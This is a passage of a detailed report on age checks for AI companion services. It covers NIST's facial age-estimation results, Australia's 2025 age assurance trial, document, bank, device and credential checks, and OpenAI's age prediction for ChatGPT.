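A selfie is one of the simplest replacements for a birthdate box, because software can estimate an age from it in about a second or less. Since 2024, NIST has published tests of such software on millions of official photographs of people of known age. Face checks therefore have error rates from an independent tester, which most of the operators' other controls lack.

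### From a photograph to an age

An age-estimation model is usually a deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training on faces of known age changes those numbers to bring the model's estimates closer to the true ages. When a user takes a selfie, the software finds the face and passes its pixels through the network, which produces an estimated age such as 22.4. The operator compares this estimate with its challenge age and can then delete the photograph, because estimating age does not require identifying the user. Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person.

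The network has to separate signs of age from other things that change a picture, such as lighting, focus, expression, glasses, make-up and the shape of the face. Hanaoka and colleagues showed how hard this is by running six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. All six overestimated his age in nearly every picture, typically by around five years, and their estimates also jumped from one day to the next. A 17-year-old whose age the software overestimated in the same way could often pass a check for adults.

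### Measuring the errors

The most common measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one. For N photographs:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

This measure ignores the direction of an error. If the software puts one 17-year-old at 14 and another at 20, it is three years out both times, but only the second error brings a minor closer to passing as an adult. The two error rates for an 18+ service with a challenge age of T are more useful:

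False acceptance rate = (minors with an estimated age of T or more) ÷ (all minors tested)

False rejection rate = (adults with an estimated age below T) ÷ (all adults tested)

A good MAE does not guarantee a good false acceptance rate. In the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, one algorithm from Incode and one from Ondato had the same MAE, 3.1 years, for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office photographs. At a challenge age of 25, Incode's algorithm accepted 5.3% of 17-year-olds and Ondato's accepted 10.8%. A vendor's average error is therefore not enough for an operator, who most needs the false acceptance rate.

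### How NIST runs the test

NIST keeps the evaluation open indefinitely. Developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months. NIST tests each algorithm without inspecting how it works, using four sets of photographs that NIST (2026) describes in its results for each algorithm.

| Image set | Where officials took the photographs | Number | Ages | Conditions |
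|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | US consulates in Mexico | 6.2 million | 0–99 | Mostly live, some copies of prints |
| Mugshot | US police bookings | 1.5 million | 17–99 | Standard equipment, head sometimes slightly turned |
| Application | US immigration offices | 1.1 million | 14–98 | Plain background, face to camera, no glasses |
| Border | US border crossings | 2.7 million | 14–91 | Webcam, often angled or badly lit |

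Challenge-25 is the measure closest to a companion operator's problem. Its main figure is the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimates to be 25 or older. NIST averages this share over twelve groups, covering both sexes from six regions of birth, so that good results for a large group don't mask poor results for a small one.

Seventeen-year-olds are the hardest minors to screen out. The best algorithm in the August 2025 update, from Idemia, accepted 1.9% of them but only 0.1% of 14-year-olds.

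### Progress since 2024

In the first report, in May 2024, Incode had the lowest false acceptance rate for 17-year-olds on the application photographs, at 4.7%. Neurotechnology's algorithm, the worst of the six, accepted 35.3%. That September, Idemia's first entry roughly halved the best rate to 2.4%, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Idemia's next algorithm reached 1.9% in 2025. By 15 May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest rate, 1.7%, with a margin of error of 1.0 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

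Most of the improvement in the best rate came in the first four months. The best rate has since moved by less than its margin of error, and Dermalog's lead over Idemia could be due to chance. Developers that started out weaker have improved much more, including Dermalog, whose version submitted in January 2025 accepted 15.2% of 17-year-olds.

These gains protect children only if operators use the better software. At the same challenge age, the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update accepted between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds, and only eight accepted fewer than 5%. An operator that says it uses facial age estimation could therefore have anything from a fairly strong check to one that more than half of 17-year-olds would pass.

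An operator that admits teenagers to an under-18 mode but excludes younger children has a harder problem, because it must also tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* gives Yoti's MAE of about 2.5 years as the lowest for ages 13 to 16 in the first report. That average error is far too large for enforcing a boundary between neighbouring ages.

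### What a higher challenge age does

If an operator set the pass mark at 18 with no margin, small overestimates would let 17-year-olds through. Hanaoka and colleagues charted the effect of different pass marks using the border photographs. The figures below are for Incode's algorithm, which had the lowest rate on the application photographs in that report.

| Result on border photographs | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 25 |
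|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old girls admitted | 77% | 33% |
| 17-year-old boys admitted | 67% | 11% |
| 20-year-old women sent to a second check | 14% | 55% |
| 20-year-old men sent to a second check | 10% | 70% |

With the age threshold at 18, the software stopped few 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 stopped most of them, though a third of the girls still got through, and it also sent most 20-year-olds to a second check. These results are from webcam images. The same algorithm did much better on office photographs, where it accepted 4.7% of 17-year-olds with the threshold at 25.

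An operator can choose a false acceptance rate and work out the challenge age that achieves it. To accept no more than 1% of 17-year-olds in the application photographs, the six algorithms in the first report needed challenge ages between 29 and 33. By August 2025, Idemia, Regula and Cognitec each had an algorithm that met this limit with a challenge age of 28.

With a challenge age of 25, even an algorithm that made no errors would send everyone aged 18 to 24 to a second check. Those seven years of age make up 13% of NIST's average for adults, which weights each year from 18 to 71 equally. Idemia's 2025 algorithm sent 14.0% of adults to a second check, so more accurate software could lower that rate only slightly unless the challenge age comes down. Some algorithms send fewer adults because they overestimate ages. Viante's sent only 3.6%, but it also accepted 37.3% of 17-year-olds.

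Hanaoka and colleagues describe their averages for minors as giving less weight to younger children, but the formula they print gives them more. They assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to beat a check but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. Their published rates for each age reproduce the averages only if a 14-year-old counts about 20 times as much as a 17-year-old. The figure of 16 false acceptances per 1,000 minors for Yoti's algorithm at a challenge age of 25 comes from one of these averages. With the weights they describe, it would be about 54 per 1,000.

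Neither version necessarily suits a companion app. NIST calls its assumption ad hoc and advises analysts to replace it with local evidence. The keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues found that sexual role-play was more common among younger children, though its sample was unusual. Operators could learn the ages of users who pass by checking the documents of a random sample of them.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

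In the August 2025 update, 30 of the 33 algorithms accepted girls more often than boys when tested on application photographs of 14- to 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Yoti's newest algorithm at the time accepted 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. Idemia's accepted 0.9% of the girls and 0.2% of the boys, which is a smaller gap in percentage points but still a large ratio.

Region of birth also affects the results, and its effect differs between developers. The table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds whom each algorithm accepted at a challenge age of 25. East Africa, East Asia and Eastern Europe are three of the six regions in the test.

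| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, June 2025 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Yoti, July 2025 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Incode, March 2025 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dermalog, January 2025 | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology, July 2024 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 37 | 6 |

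Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since some groups had only a few hundred photographs. The smallest group, West African boys, had 316, and a recorded rate of zero in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The large differences are well beyond what chance would explain. With Dermalog's algorithm, for example, Eastern European girls were about five times as likely as Eastern European boys to pass.

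NIST has no results by skin type. Researchers often classify skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Hanaoka and colleagues rejected it because it measures pigmentation poorly, lighting and camera settings change how skin looks in a photograph, and skin tone is only one of many features that a network can use. They used country of birth as a rough guide to ethnicity instead.

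NIST left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, including the US, the UK and France, to keep the guide meaningful. None of the six regions covers Latin America or the Middle East. The comparison therefore gives no error rate for Black or Hispanic teenagers born in the US, who are a large part of the American market for companion operators.

Skin tone alone would not explain the pattern. Dermalog's first algorithm accepted 31% of 17-year-old girls from Eastern Europe and 7% of those from West Africa, while Neurotechnology's first accepted 6% of Eastern European boys and 84% of West African boys. If darker skin simply made software overestimate age, both algorithms would have accepted a larger share of the West Africans.

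A more likely cause is the training data. Networks generally do worse on groups that are scarce in their training photographs, and each developer collects its own. Neurotechnology's second algorithm cut the rate for West African boys from 84% to 10%, while the rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%. Adding photographs of African faces to the training data could produce this result, but NIST does not inspect training data, so this explanation is an inference.

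The sex gap is harder to explain. Training data may also contribute to it, and so may make-up, which can change how old a face looks. NIST has not measured the effect of either.

### Who bears which error

An algorithm that consistently overestimates the ages of one group lets through more minors from that group and holds back fewer of the group's adults. Incode's algorithm followed this pattern on border photographs. At a challenge age of 25, it let through three times as many 17-year-old girls as 17-year-old boys, and it sent fewer 20-year-old women than men to a second check. Entrust's Onfido algorithm, new in May 2026, wrongly held back 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women, according to Biometric Update, so more men would have to produce documents.

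Less precise age estimates for a group can also increase both errors, so that more of its minors are accepted and more of its adults are turned away. Yoti's first algorithm accepted 19.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the border photographs and 10.3% of boys. It also placed about 14% of 30-year-old South Asian women below 25, compared with 1.4% of South-East Asian men of the same age. Raising the challenge age would have protected more of the girls, but it would also have turned away more adult women, whom the software already rejected too often.

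If the software estimates that a 30-year-old woman is 24, she is usually only delayed, but if it estimates that a 16-year-old girl is 26, she gets the adult product, and nobody is likely to tell her parents or the operator about the mistake. This is a reason to judge a face check by its false acceptance rate in the group where it performs worst, as well as by its average. The worst rate in the table above is about 3% for Idemia's 2025 algorithm and 12% for Yoti's.

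### From official photographs to phone selfies

Most algorithms in NIST's first report did worse on border webcam photographs than on immigration-office photographs. Incode's false acceptance rate at 25 rose from 0.6% to 6.5% for boys aged 14 to 17, and from 3.3% to 17.7% for girls. Hanaoka and colleagues also compared photographs of the same people taken in both settings, no more than two years apart. Most algorithms again made larger errors on the border photographs, so the change of setting itself had made the task harder.

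The ranking also changed. Unissey's algorithm did slightly better on the border photographs than on the office ones, and its 13.0% rate for 17-year-olds was the lowest on the border photographs, according to Biometric Update. An operator that had picked Incode for its 4.7% rate on office photographs would have picked the wrong algorithm for webcams.

Phone selfies probably differ from both sets. A modern phone records far more detail than the border images, which measure only 240 by 300 pixels, and an app can ask the user to move into better light. But the user holds the camera close to the face, could be in any room, and may be wearing glasses. Four of the six algorithms in the first report made larger errors on people with glasses. The office and border rates may therefore not apply to selfies, and only tests in live use can establish the rate that does.

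In one small experiment that did use a phone, Patrick Grother, one of the NIST researchers, filmed himself for 60 seconds, and the team ran the six algorithms on each of the 1,688 frames. The estimates varied even while he sat almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. A test of one adult doesn't show how large the effect is in teenagers. But for a 17-year-old whose estimated age is close to the challenge age, the result may depend on which frame the app captures, and therefore on whether the app allows repeated attempts.

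NIST tests prototypes, which may differ from the versions that vendors sell. It also does not test live sessions, in which an app can reject a blurred picture or ask the user to turn their head. These steps could make a commercial check perform better than the algorithm did in the benchmark.

NIST's published error rates would be higher if people were trying to deceive the software. NIST does not measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or attempts to show the camera something other than the user's own face. The 17-year-olds in its photographs were applying for immigration documents or crossing a border, and had nothing to gain by looking 25. A teenager who wants an adult companion has a reason to look older, and those who already do may be the most likely to try to pass as adults.

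## Field trials of identity documents, device signals and digital credentials

Checking the date of birth on a passport avoids the errors of several years that let 17-year-olds past face scans, which can only estimate age. However, the passport could be forged or belong to someone else. In 2025, a government-funded trial in Australia tested document checks, face estimation and several other methods, and produced some of the few published error rates for checks on live users.

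### From a passport to "over 18"

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025) divides verification into three stages: finding a date of birth, binding it to the right person and reporting the result to the service. When the check uses an identity document, the user photographs it and text-recognition software reads the date. Some apps read the chip in a passport instead. The issuing country digitally signs the chip's data, so the software can detect any later change.

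The software then looks for signs of forgery by checking features such as holograms and watermarks, comparing the layout with known templates and running classifiers trained to spot tampering. Most systems in the trial were good at catching fakes, including AI-generated ones. Only some could check whether the owner of a genuine document had reported it lost or stolen, because that requires querying an official database.

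The user then takes a live selfie. The app may ask them to blink or turn their head, or a model may look for signs that the camera is pointing at a photograph or a screen. Face recognition software compares the selfie with the picture on the document. If they match, the system works out the user's age and sends the operator an answer such as "over 18: yes", so the operator doesn't need to see the document or the birthdate.

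### Bank, card and phone accounts

Banks have usually verified their customers' birthdates already, so an age check can reuse that work. ConnectID, an Australian service, sends the user to their bank's app, where they log in and agree to share the result of the check. The bank then tells the operator whether the user is over 18, and ConnectID never sees the user's details.

An age-check company that uses a mobile operator's records usually compares them with personal details the user enters. A credit card check is more indirect, since it relies on the rule that only adults can hold the card.

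All of these depend on how well someone else checked the customer's age, perhaps years ago. They also show only that the user can access an account. If a parent pays for a teenager's phone, the birthdate on the contract may be the parent's.

### Age signals from app stores and devices

A device signal also reuses another company's record of the user's age, in this case the birthdate on their Apple or Google account. Apple's Declared Age Range and a similar Google interface for the Play store give an app the user's age band. If the band is 16 to 17, for example, the operator can switch on its under-18 mode.

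In mid-2025, age checks by app stores were still largely an idea. The trial's preliminary report, quoted in papers that Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, later released, called them "unproven" because Apple and Google had not adopted them and nobody had independently verified the ages in users' accounts. Apple has since adopted them, and has partly addressed the lack of independent verification by checking ages itself in a few countries and in Texas. Elsewhere, a signal that a user is an adult may still rest on a false birthdate entered by a 14-year-old.

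Neither company's signal appears to have a published error rate from an independent test. Measuring that rate would require checking the real ages of people whose devices report them as adults, including children who use a parent's tablet. Until someone does this, an operator can't know how many minors a signal would let through.

The preliminary report also included a privacy objection. A check on a whole device or platform collects data about people who may never open an adult app, while a check inside the companion app affects only those who want to use it. But one check by Apple could replace a dozen by smaller companies, so fewer firms would handle the user's passport. Which approach exposes less data depends mainly on how many adult services a person uses.

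### Proving an age without giving a name

An issuer, such as a licensing authority, checks a person's identity once and puts a signed record, called a digital credential, in a wallet app on their phone. The person can then use the credential to prove their age. The mobile driving licence, already in use in Queensland, is one example.

To let the user reveal one fact at a time, the issuer combines each fact with its own random number and runs them through a hash function, which produces a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse:

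code = H(random number, fact)

The issuer then signs the list of codes. When a companion app asks for proof of age, the wallet sends the signed list, the single fact "over 18: true" and that fact's random number. The app recomputes the code, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature. The app can't work out the name, address or birthdate from their codes because it doesn't have their random numbers.

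One weakness is that two services that receive the same signed list can compare copies and discover that they have the same customer. Wallets can avoid this by using each credential only once, or by using a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the app verify that the user holds a valid credential without seeing the signed list. Sedicii, a company in the Australian trial, offers such proofs.

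Several of the trial's wallet systems were still prototypes, but the EU is trying to make the approach routine. Duball's *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced on 15 April 2026 that an EU age-verification app was "technically ready". The app uses the technical framework of the EU's planned digital identity wallets. According to Biometric Update's *Europe's age verification app reaches technical readiness*, it accepts passports, national identity cards and digital IDs, and France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland were the furthest along.

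Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) recommended, but did not require, making the app available to citizens by the end of the year. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* notes that the other twenty member states had not stated their own timelines, and that delays to the identity wallets could delay the app too. Some governments would rather use their own systems, according to Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app, but member states are wary*.

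The announcements cover privacy and readiness, and there seems to be no published measurement of how many minors the app would wrongly pass. Its cryptography should make credentials very hard to forge. The more likely failures are an error in issuing the credential or a child using an adult's unlocked phone.

### What Australia tested

The Australian government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, to run the trial. The company's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) covers 48 vendors offering one or more of age verification, age estimation from faces and voices, age inference, parental controls and parental consent. About 1,250 to 1,300 people took part at 11 schools in five states and territories. Adults and children also acted as mystery shoppers, trying to get past age checks as ordinary users would.

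For age verification alone, the scheme counted 9,420 tests in schools and 2,514 by mystery shoppers. It gives these results for the shoppers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False acceptances, as a share of people under the age limit | 2.95% |
| False rejections, as a share of people over the age limit | 3.07% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.05% |

At that rate, about 30 of every 1,000 minors would get through. However, the scheme's summary graphic attributes the two error rates to the "best-performing systems", while the chapter on accuracy presents them as results for the whole sample. If the graphic is right, typical systems did worse.

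The overall accuracy is also odd. The scheme defines it as the share of all decisions that were correct, so it must lie between 96.93% and 97.05%, depending on the mix of ages. It could reach 97.05% only if nearly everyone tested was under the age limit. The scheme may have subtracted the false acceptance rate from 100% instead. This makes little practical difference, but suggests that nobody checked the headline figures very closely.

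A bigger limitation is that the tests mixed age limits of 13, 16 and 18 and several kinds of verification. The 328 shoppers each did nearly eight tests on average, so one person with an easily misread document could have caused several errors. The rate therefore isn't a good estimate of how often a 17-year-old would pass a document check for an adult companion.

Results for one vendor, Verifymy, suggest that some of these checks may not have relied on documents at all. At the age limit of 18, its system wrongly rejected up to 50% of 18- and 19-year-olds and 17% of people aged 25 or over. A birthdate on a document is just as easy to read for someone who has just turned 18, so the system appears to have estimated age from faces, with documents as a fallback. Many vendors combine the two methods. An operator that buys "age verification" should ask which method determines the result for most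 users.

The 2.95% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of 17-year-olds that NIST's best face algorithm accepted with a challenge age of 25, so the two figures can't show whether documents are better. NIST used official photographs of people who weren't trying to pass as older, while the shoppers used real products and some tried to get around them. The scheme also warns against comparing accuracy across methods.

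### The face results and the schoolchildren

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports 28,514 face-estimation tests, with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems. The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, re-analysed the data and found that 23,040 of these tests (81%) used batches of images of unclear origin. Only 833 of the records for people aged 17 and over came from live tests.

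Results from the schools were much worse. With an age limit of 16, Yoti's system accepted 30% of 13-year-olds and 56% of 15-year-olds, while Privately's accepted 43% of 10-year-olds and 87% of 15-year-olds. The group took these figures from the trial's reports on each vendor, so they don't depend on the group's opposition to age checks.

These results don't show how the systems would perform at an age limit of 18 with a challenge age of 25. The scheme also says that testing an exact limit without a margin misunderstands the technology. That is a fair answer for the 15-year-olds, whose ages are close to the limit, but a poor one for Privately's 10-year-olds, because a margin large enough to stop them would hold back a great many adults.

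### Differences between groups

The scheme found no statistically significant differences by ethnicity, sex or age in the selfie matching used for document checks. This is plausible, because matching two pictures of one person doesn't depend on how faces in a given group age. But some facial age estimation systems were less accurate for older adults, people who were not white and people who looked female, particularly near the age limits.

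The main report nevertheless concludes that the systems performed "broadly consistently", with no substantial difference for First Nations people. The Free Speech Union argues that the skin-tone comparison behind this finding used only the batch images, and that skin tone doesn't capture every way faces differ. If so, the test might have missed a difference, and the finding carries less weight. The scheme acknowledges that developers' training data includes too few Indigenous faces.

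### Was "private" a finding?

The main report's headline finding is that age assurance can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively". It adds that no single method suits every service and that none is guaranteed to work in every setting. It also says the trial didn't set out to test whether every product worked as its vendor claimed. This is hard to reconcile with another headline finding, that the trial had independently validated vendors' claims.

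The word "privately" drew the sharpest criticism. In April 2025, the OAIC wrote to the scheme that the trial had not assessed any technology against Australian privacy law and should make this clear. It quoted the trial's plan, which put technical testing of privacy protection out of scope. Much of the evidence came from comparing vendors' statements about their practices with their published privacy policies, a method that would not detect a false claim made in both.

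John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* calls the approach "privacy washing" and compares the report to marketing material. Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* sides with the scheme, saying Pane had demanded evidence he knew was coming. It also reports that Tim Levy of Qoria, which makes children's safety software, had left the board earlier.

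The final report meets the regulator's main request by saying that the trial did not check compliance with Australian law. However, the OAIC had objected to a late draft because its language "overstates the privacy evaluation". The trial is stronger evidence that the technology works on ordinary phones than that vendors handle data as promised.

The trial tested forged documents and attempts to fool the camera, although critics also complain that it ignored how easily people could get around the checks. Despite those tests, Biometric Update's *In Australia, platforms skirt age laws, but the problem isn't age assurance* replies that circumvention was outside the trial's scope. The trial doesn't give a circumvention rate for children who have help from an adult.

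### What each check proves

A reliable age check for a companion AI has to establish that the age record is genuine, that its owner is present, and that the same person is still using the account later. The methods differ mostly on the first two.

| Method | Is the age record genuine? | Is its owner present? | Is the same person chatting a week later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a document | Usually, if the forgery checks are good | Not shown | Not shown |
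| Document and live selfie | Usually, if the forgery checks are good | Usually | Not shown |
| Bank login | Yes, if the bank's record is right | Shows only that the user can log in | Not shown |
| Credit card | Indirectly | Shows only that the user has the card details | Not shown |
| App store or device signal | Depends on how the age was established | Shows only that the user has the device | Shows only that the account is the same |
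| Digital credential | Yes, if the issuer's check was sound | Shows only that the user can unlock the wallet | Not shown |

The last column matters a lot for companion apps because their users come back for months. If an adult passes the check and a younger brother later opens the app on the same account, the operator will treat him as an adult, even if the document check was perfect.

An operator could periodically ask for a new selfie and use it to estimate the user's age again. This requires no stored data but brings back the errors of face estimation. Comparing the selfie with the face from the original check is more accurate, but the operator must keep a record of that face. As a compromise, Trust Stamp, a vendor in the trial, turns the face into a code that it says nobody can reverse. The code must still be stored for months, so it is hard to keep checking users this way while promising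 to delete all their data immediately.

### Adults without documents

Adults without a passport, a driving licence or a bank account have nothing to present, so the trial's false rejection rate may leave them out. This group may matter more than the adults the rate includes.

In Australia, many people in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities lack birth certificates or licences. The scheme also cites an index of digital inclusion, which covers things like internet access and digital skills. The remote Gäṉgaṉ homeland scored 39.0, against a national average of 73.2. Some vendors offer alternatives, such as in-person checks, community records or a trusted person who vouches for the user. These can help, but a small companion company may not want to pay for them.

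A companion operator could retain unverified adults as customers by giving them the under-18 mode, which would remove sexual conversation but let them keep the companion. Losing sexual conversation is a smaller harm than being shut out of a bank or a government service, though an adult who lives alone far from a town may disagree.

### Stored documents and breaches

Checking identity documents creates copies that are valuable to thieves. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. The contractor had been using the photographs to review appeals about users' ages. Every age check needs an appeals process, the part that was breached here, because all age checks sometimes reject adults.

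A similar breach at a companion company could be worse, because an attacker might be able to link a passport to months of sexual conversations. Using a separate supplier that returns only a yes or no makes that link harder to establish. The scheme found this separation useful because it set a clearer limit on what suppliers could use the data for.

The industry's main reply is that a company can't leak data it doesn't have. Privately's software estimates age entirely on the user's phone and sends no image anywhere. Most verification vendors in the trial said they kept only a scrambled transaction code after a check. That reply is a strong argument for processing on the device, because outsiders can inspect what an app sends. A promise to delete images from a server is much harder to verify, and the trial largely took vendors at their word.

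A minority of vendors kept selfies or copies of identity documents for every user, in case a regulator or coroner later asked how a child had passed the check. The scheme called this disproportionate and asked for clearer guidance. Electronic Frontiers Australia replied that the OAIC had been publishing such guidance for over 20 years, and that vendors should destroy the data as soon as possible.

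Companion operators have a particular reason to keep too much data from age checks. After the suits against Character.AI, a company may want proof that it checked the age of a child who was later harmed. The scheme suggests that using an independently tested system should be a sufficient defence, even if the system got that child's age wrong. If courts don't accept this, operators' lawyers will probably advise them to keep copies of users' passports.

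## Inferring age from behaviour and conversation

An operator can infer age from data it already holds, without collecting identity documents. It can also repeat the inference every week, so it could in principle detect when a child takes over an adult's account, which a single document check would miss.

The best-documented example is ChatGPT, where OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but the same method would suit a companion app.

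### From signals to a decision

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the company uses, and a later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. Each signal can point to a minor but can also mislead. The examples in the last two columns are illustrative, since OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the signals.

| Signal | What might suggest a minor | What might mislead |
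|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A birthdate under 18 | A false birthdate |
| Topics | Homework, exams, parents' rules | A teacher or parent asking about the same things |
| Hours of use | Little activity during school hours | School holidays, or an adult who works in the daytime |
| Age of the account | A recently opened account | An adult who has just joined |

No signal settles the question alone, so a classifier combines them. In a typical design, developers train the classifier on accounts whose owners' ages they know, and it then gives each new account a score: the estimated probability, p, that the user is a minor. The operator has to choose a threshold. If it considers a false acceptance k times as bad as a false rejection, it minimises the total harm from errors with this rule:

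Treat the user as a minor if p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k = 9, for example, anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor gets the under-18 mode. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the accounts with a score of 0.1 belong to minors. OpenAI's two descriptions give neither a threshold nor an error rate.

Some accounts offer too little evidence for a useful score, and OpenAI gives these users the safer version by default. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of default can matter more than the classifier. The study asked language models whether children in short recordings were over 13, when all of them were younger. GPT-4o often refused to answer, and 42.5% of the answers it did give for six-second clips were wrong. Counting every refusal as a "child"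 answer lowered the error rate to 14.7%, while counting every refusal as an "adult" answer raised it to 80.1%.

An adult whom ChatGPT has placed in the under-18 mode can appeal with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona, a contractor, checks the image and deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image, and then stops predicting that user's age.

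Exempting verified adults from age prediction gives up much of the advantage of inference. If a child later takes over a verified adult's account, the system will no longer check for signs of the change. It also won't reassess minors who wrongly passed the selfie check. But the exemption lets adults who object to the profiling end it.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI needed age prediction partly because of Sam Altman's October 2025 plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. Within days, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban argued that parents would not trust the company's age filters, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed its members in January 2026. They warned of emotional dependence and said that minors would find a way to use the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing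 advisors warned against erotic mode*.

OpenAI first scheduled the launch for December 2025, moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and postponed it again in early March. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives reasons besides age checks. Investors saw little profit in the feature, some staff thought it didn't fit the company's mission, and engineers struggled to get models to write erotica without also producing scenes of illegal acts.

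The best-known figure about OpenAI's age prediction is that, at one point, the system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Wall Street Journal reported the figure, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises that report. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

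The Next Web instead reports an error rate of about 10% for users in general. This could be the same figure rounded, a result from a later test, or a measure that also counts adults classed as minors. Because the two figures may measure different things, they don't show that the system improved.

The reply about industry standards is hard to assess because the reports do not name a standard. The 12% would fall well within the range that NIST found for face algorithms at a challenge age of 25. But NIST's range was for 17-year-olds, and the 12% apparently covers younger teenagers too, so a good face check probably does considerably better. The Journal's figure is also hard to interpret without a false rejection rate.

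ChatGPT still has no adult mode, as far as public reports show. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

OpenAI also uses age prediction for ChatGPT for Teens, an under-18 mode launched on 18 August that instructs the model not to use romantic language or call itself a friend (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The company automatically places users there if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). Placement is only useful if the teen version behaves safely, which Common Sense Media disputed based on its October tests (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

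### Twelve million accounts, but not twelve million exposures

About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, according to the Journal's report. If the system classed 12% of them as adults, that would be:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million accounts

This is an estimate of how many minors could have received adult settings, not how many had sexual conversations. No minors reached erotica through the adult mode, because OpenAI never launched it. Even after a launch, a teenager would have had to seek out a sexual conversation, and the model would have had to comply. In the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, 5% of teenagers who used assistants had used one to flirt or date. Five percent of 12 million accounts is 600,000.

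The true number could have been higher or lower. Teenagers who want sexual conversations have more reason to enter an adult birthdate, so they may be more common among the 12 million than among teenagers in general. An adult mode would also attract some teenagers who had never tried to flirt with ChatGPT. But some of the 100 million had told OpenAI they were minors, and those users get the under-18 protections whatever the classifier predicts. It is unclear from the reports whether the 12% includes them.

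OpenAI notes that an account's predicted age can change over time, so the share of minors misclassified at some point in a year could exceed 12%. In tests by Stewart and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers to clips with background noise, but after 27 questions about each child, it had made this error at least once for 68% of them. Predictions based on months of account data should be steadier than those based on a six-second clip, but the operator still has to decide whether one adult prediction is enough to lift the restrictions.

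### A screen and a gate

An operator can use age prediction as a screen, to find likely minors among users who would otherwise get the adult version, or as a gate, to keep everyone out of the adult version until they have shown that they are adults. The same 12% has very different consequences in the two cases.

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion app that allows sexual conversation, and 100 of them are minors who gave adult birthdates. Without another check, all 100 get the adult version. A screen with a 12% false acceptance rate catches 88 and misses 12. If we assume it also wrongly flags 5% of adults, 45 of the 900 adults are put in the under-18 mode and have to appeal.

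Some flagged minors would regain access on appeal. In Australia's trial, age verification wrongly passed about 3% of people under the limit. If all 88 flagged minors appealed and the check had that error rate, two or three would pass, bringing the total with access to about 15. If the operator instead required everyone to verify their age, about three of the 100 minors would pass, but all 900 adults would have to verify, compared with 45 under the screen.

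Prediction is therefore a large improvement on a birthdate box, but it is weak as the only barrier to sexual content. Altman's announcement promised erotica for verified adults, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on prediction and not on hard identity checks. If so, the 12% error rate would have directly given minors access. If OpenAI had required a document from everyone who turned on the adult mode, the document check's error rate would have mattered far more.

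### Adults in the teen version

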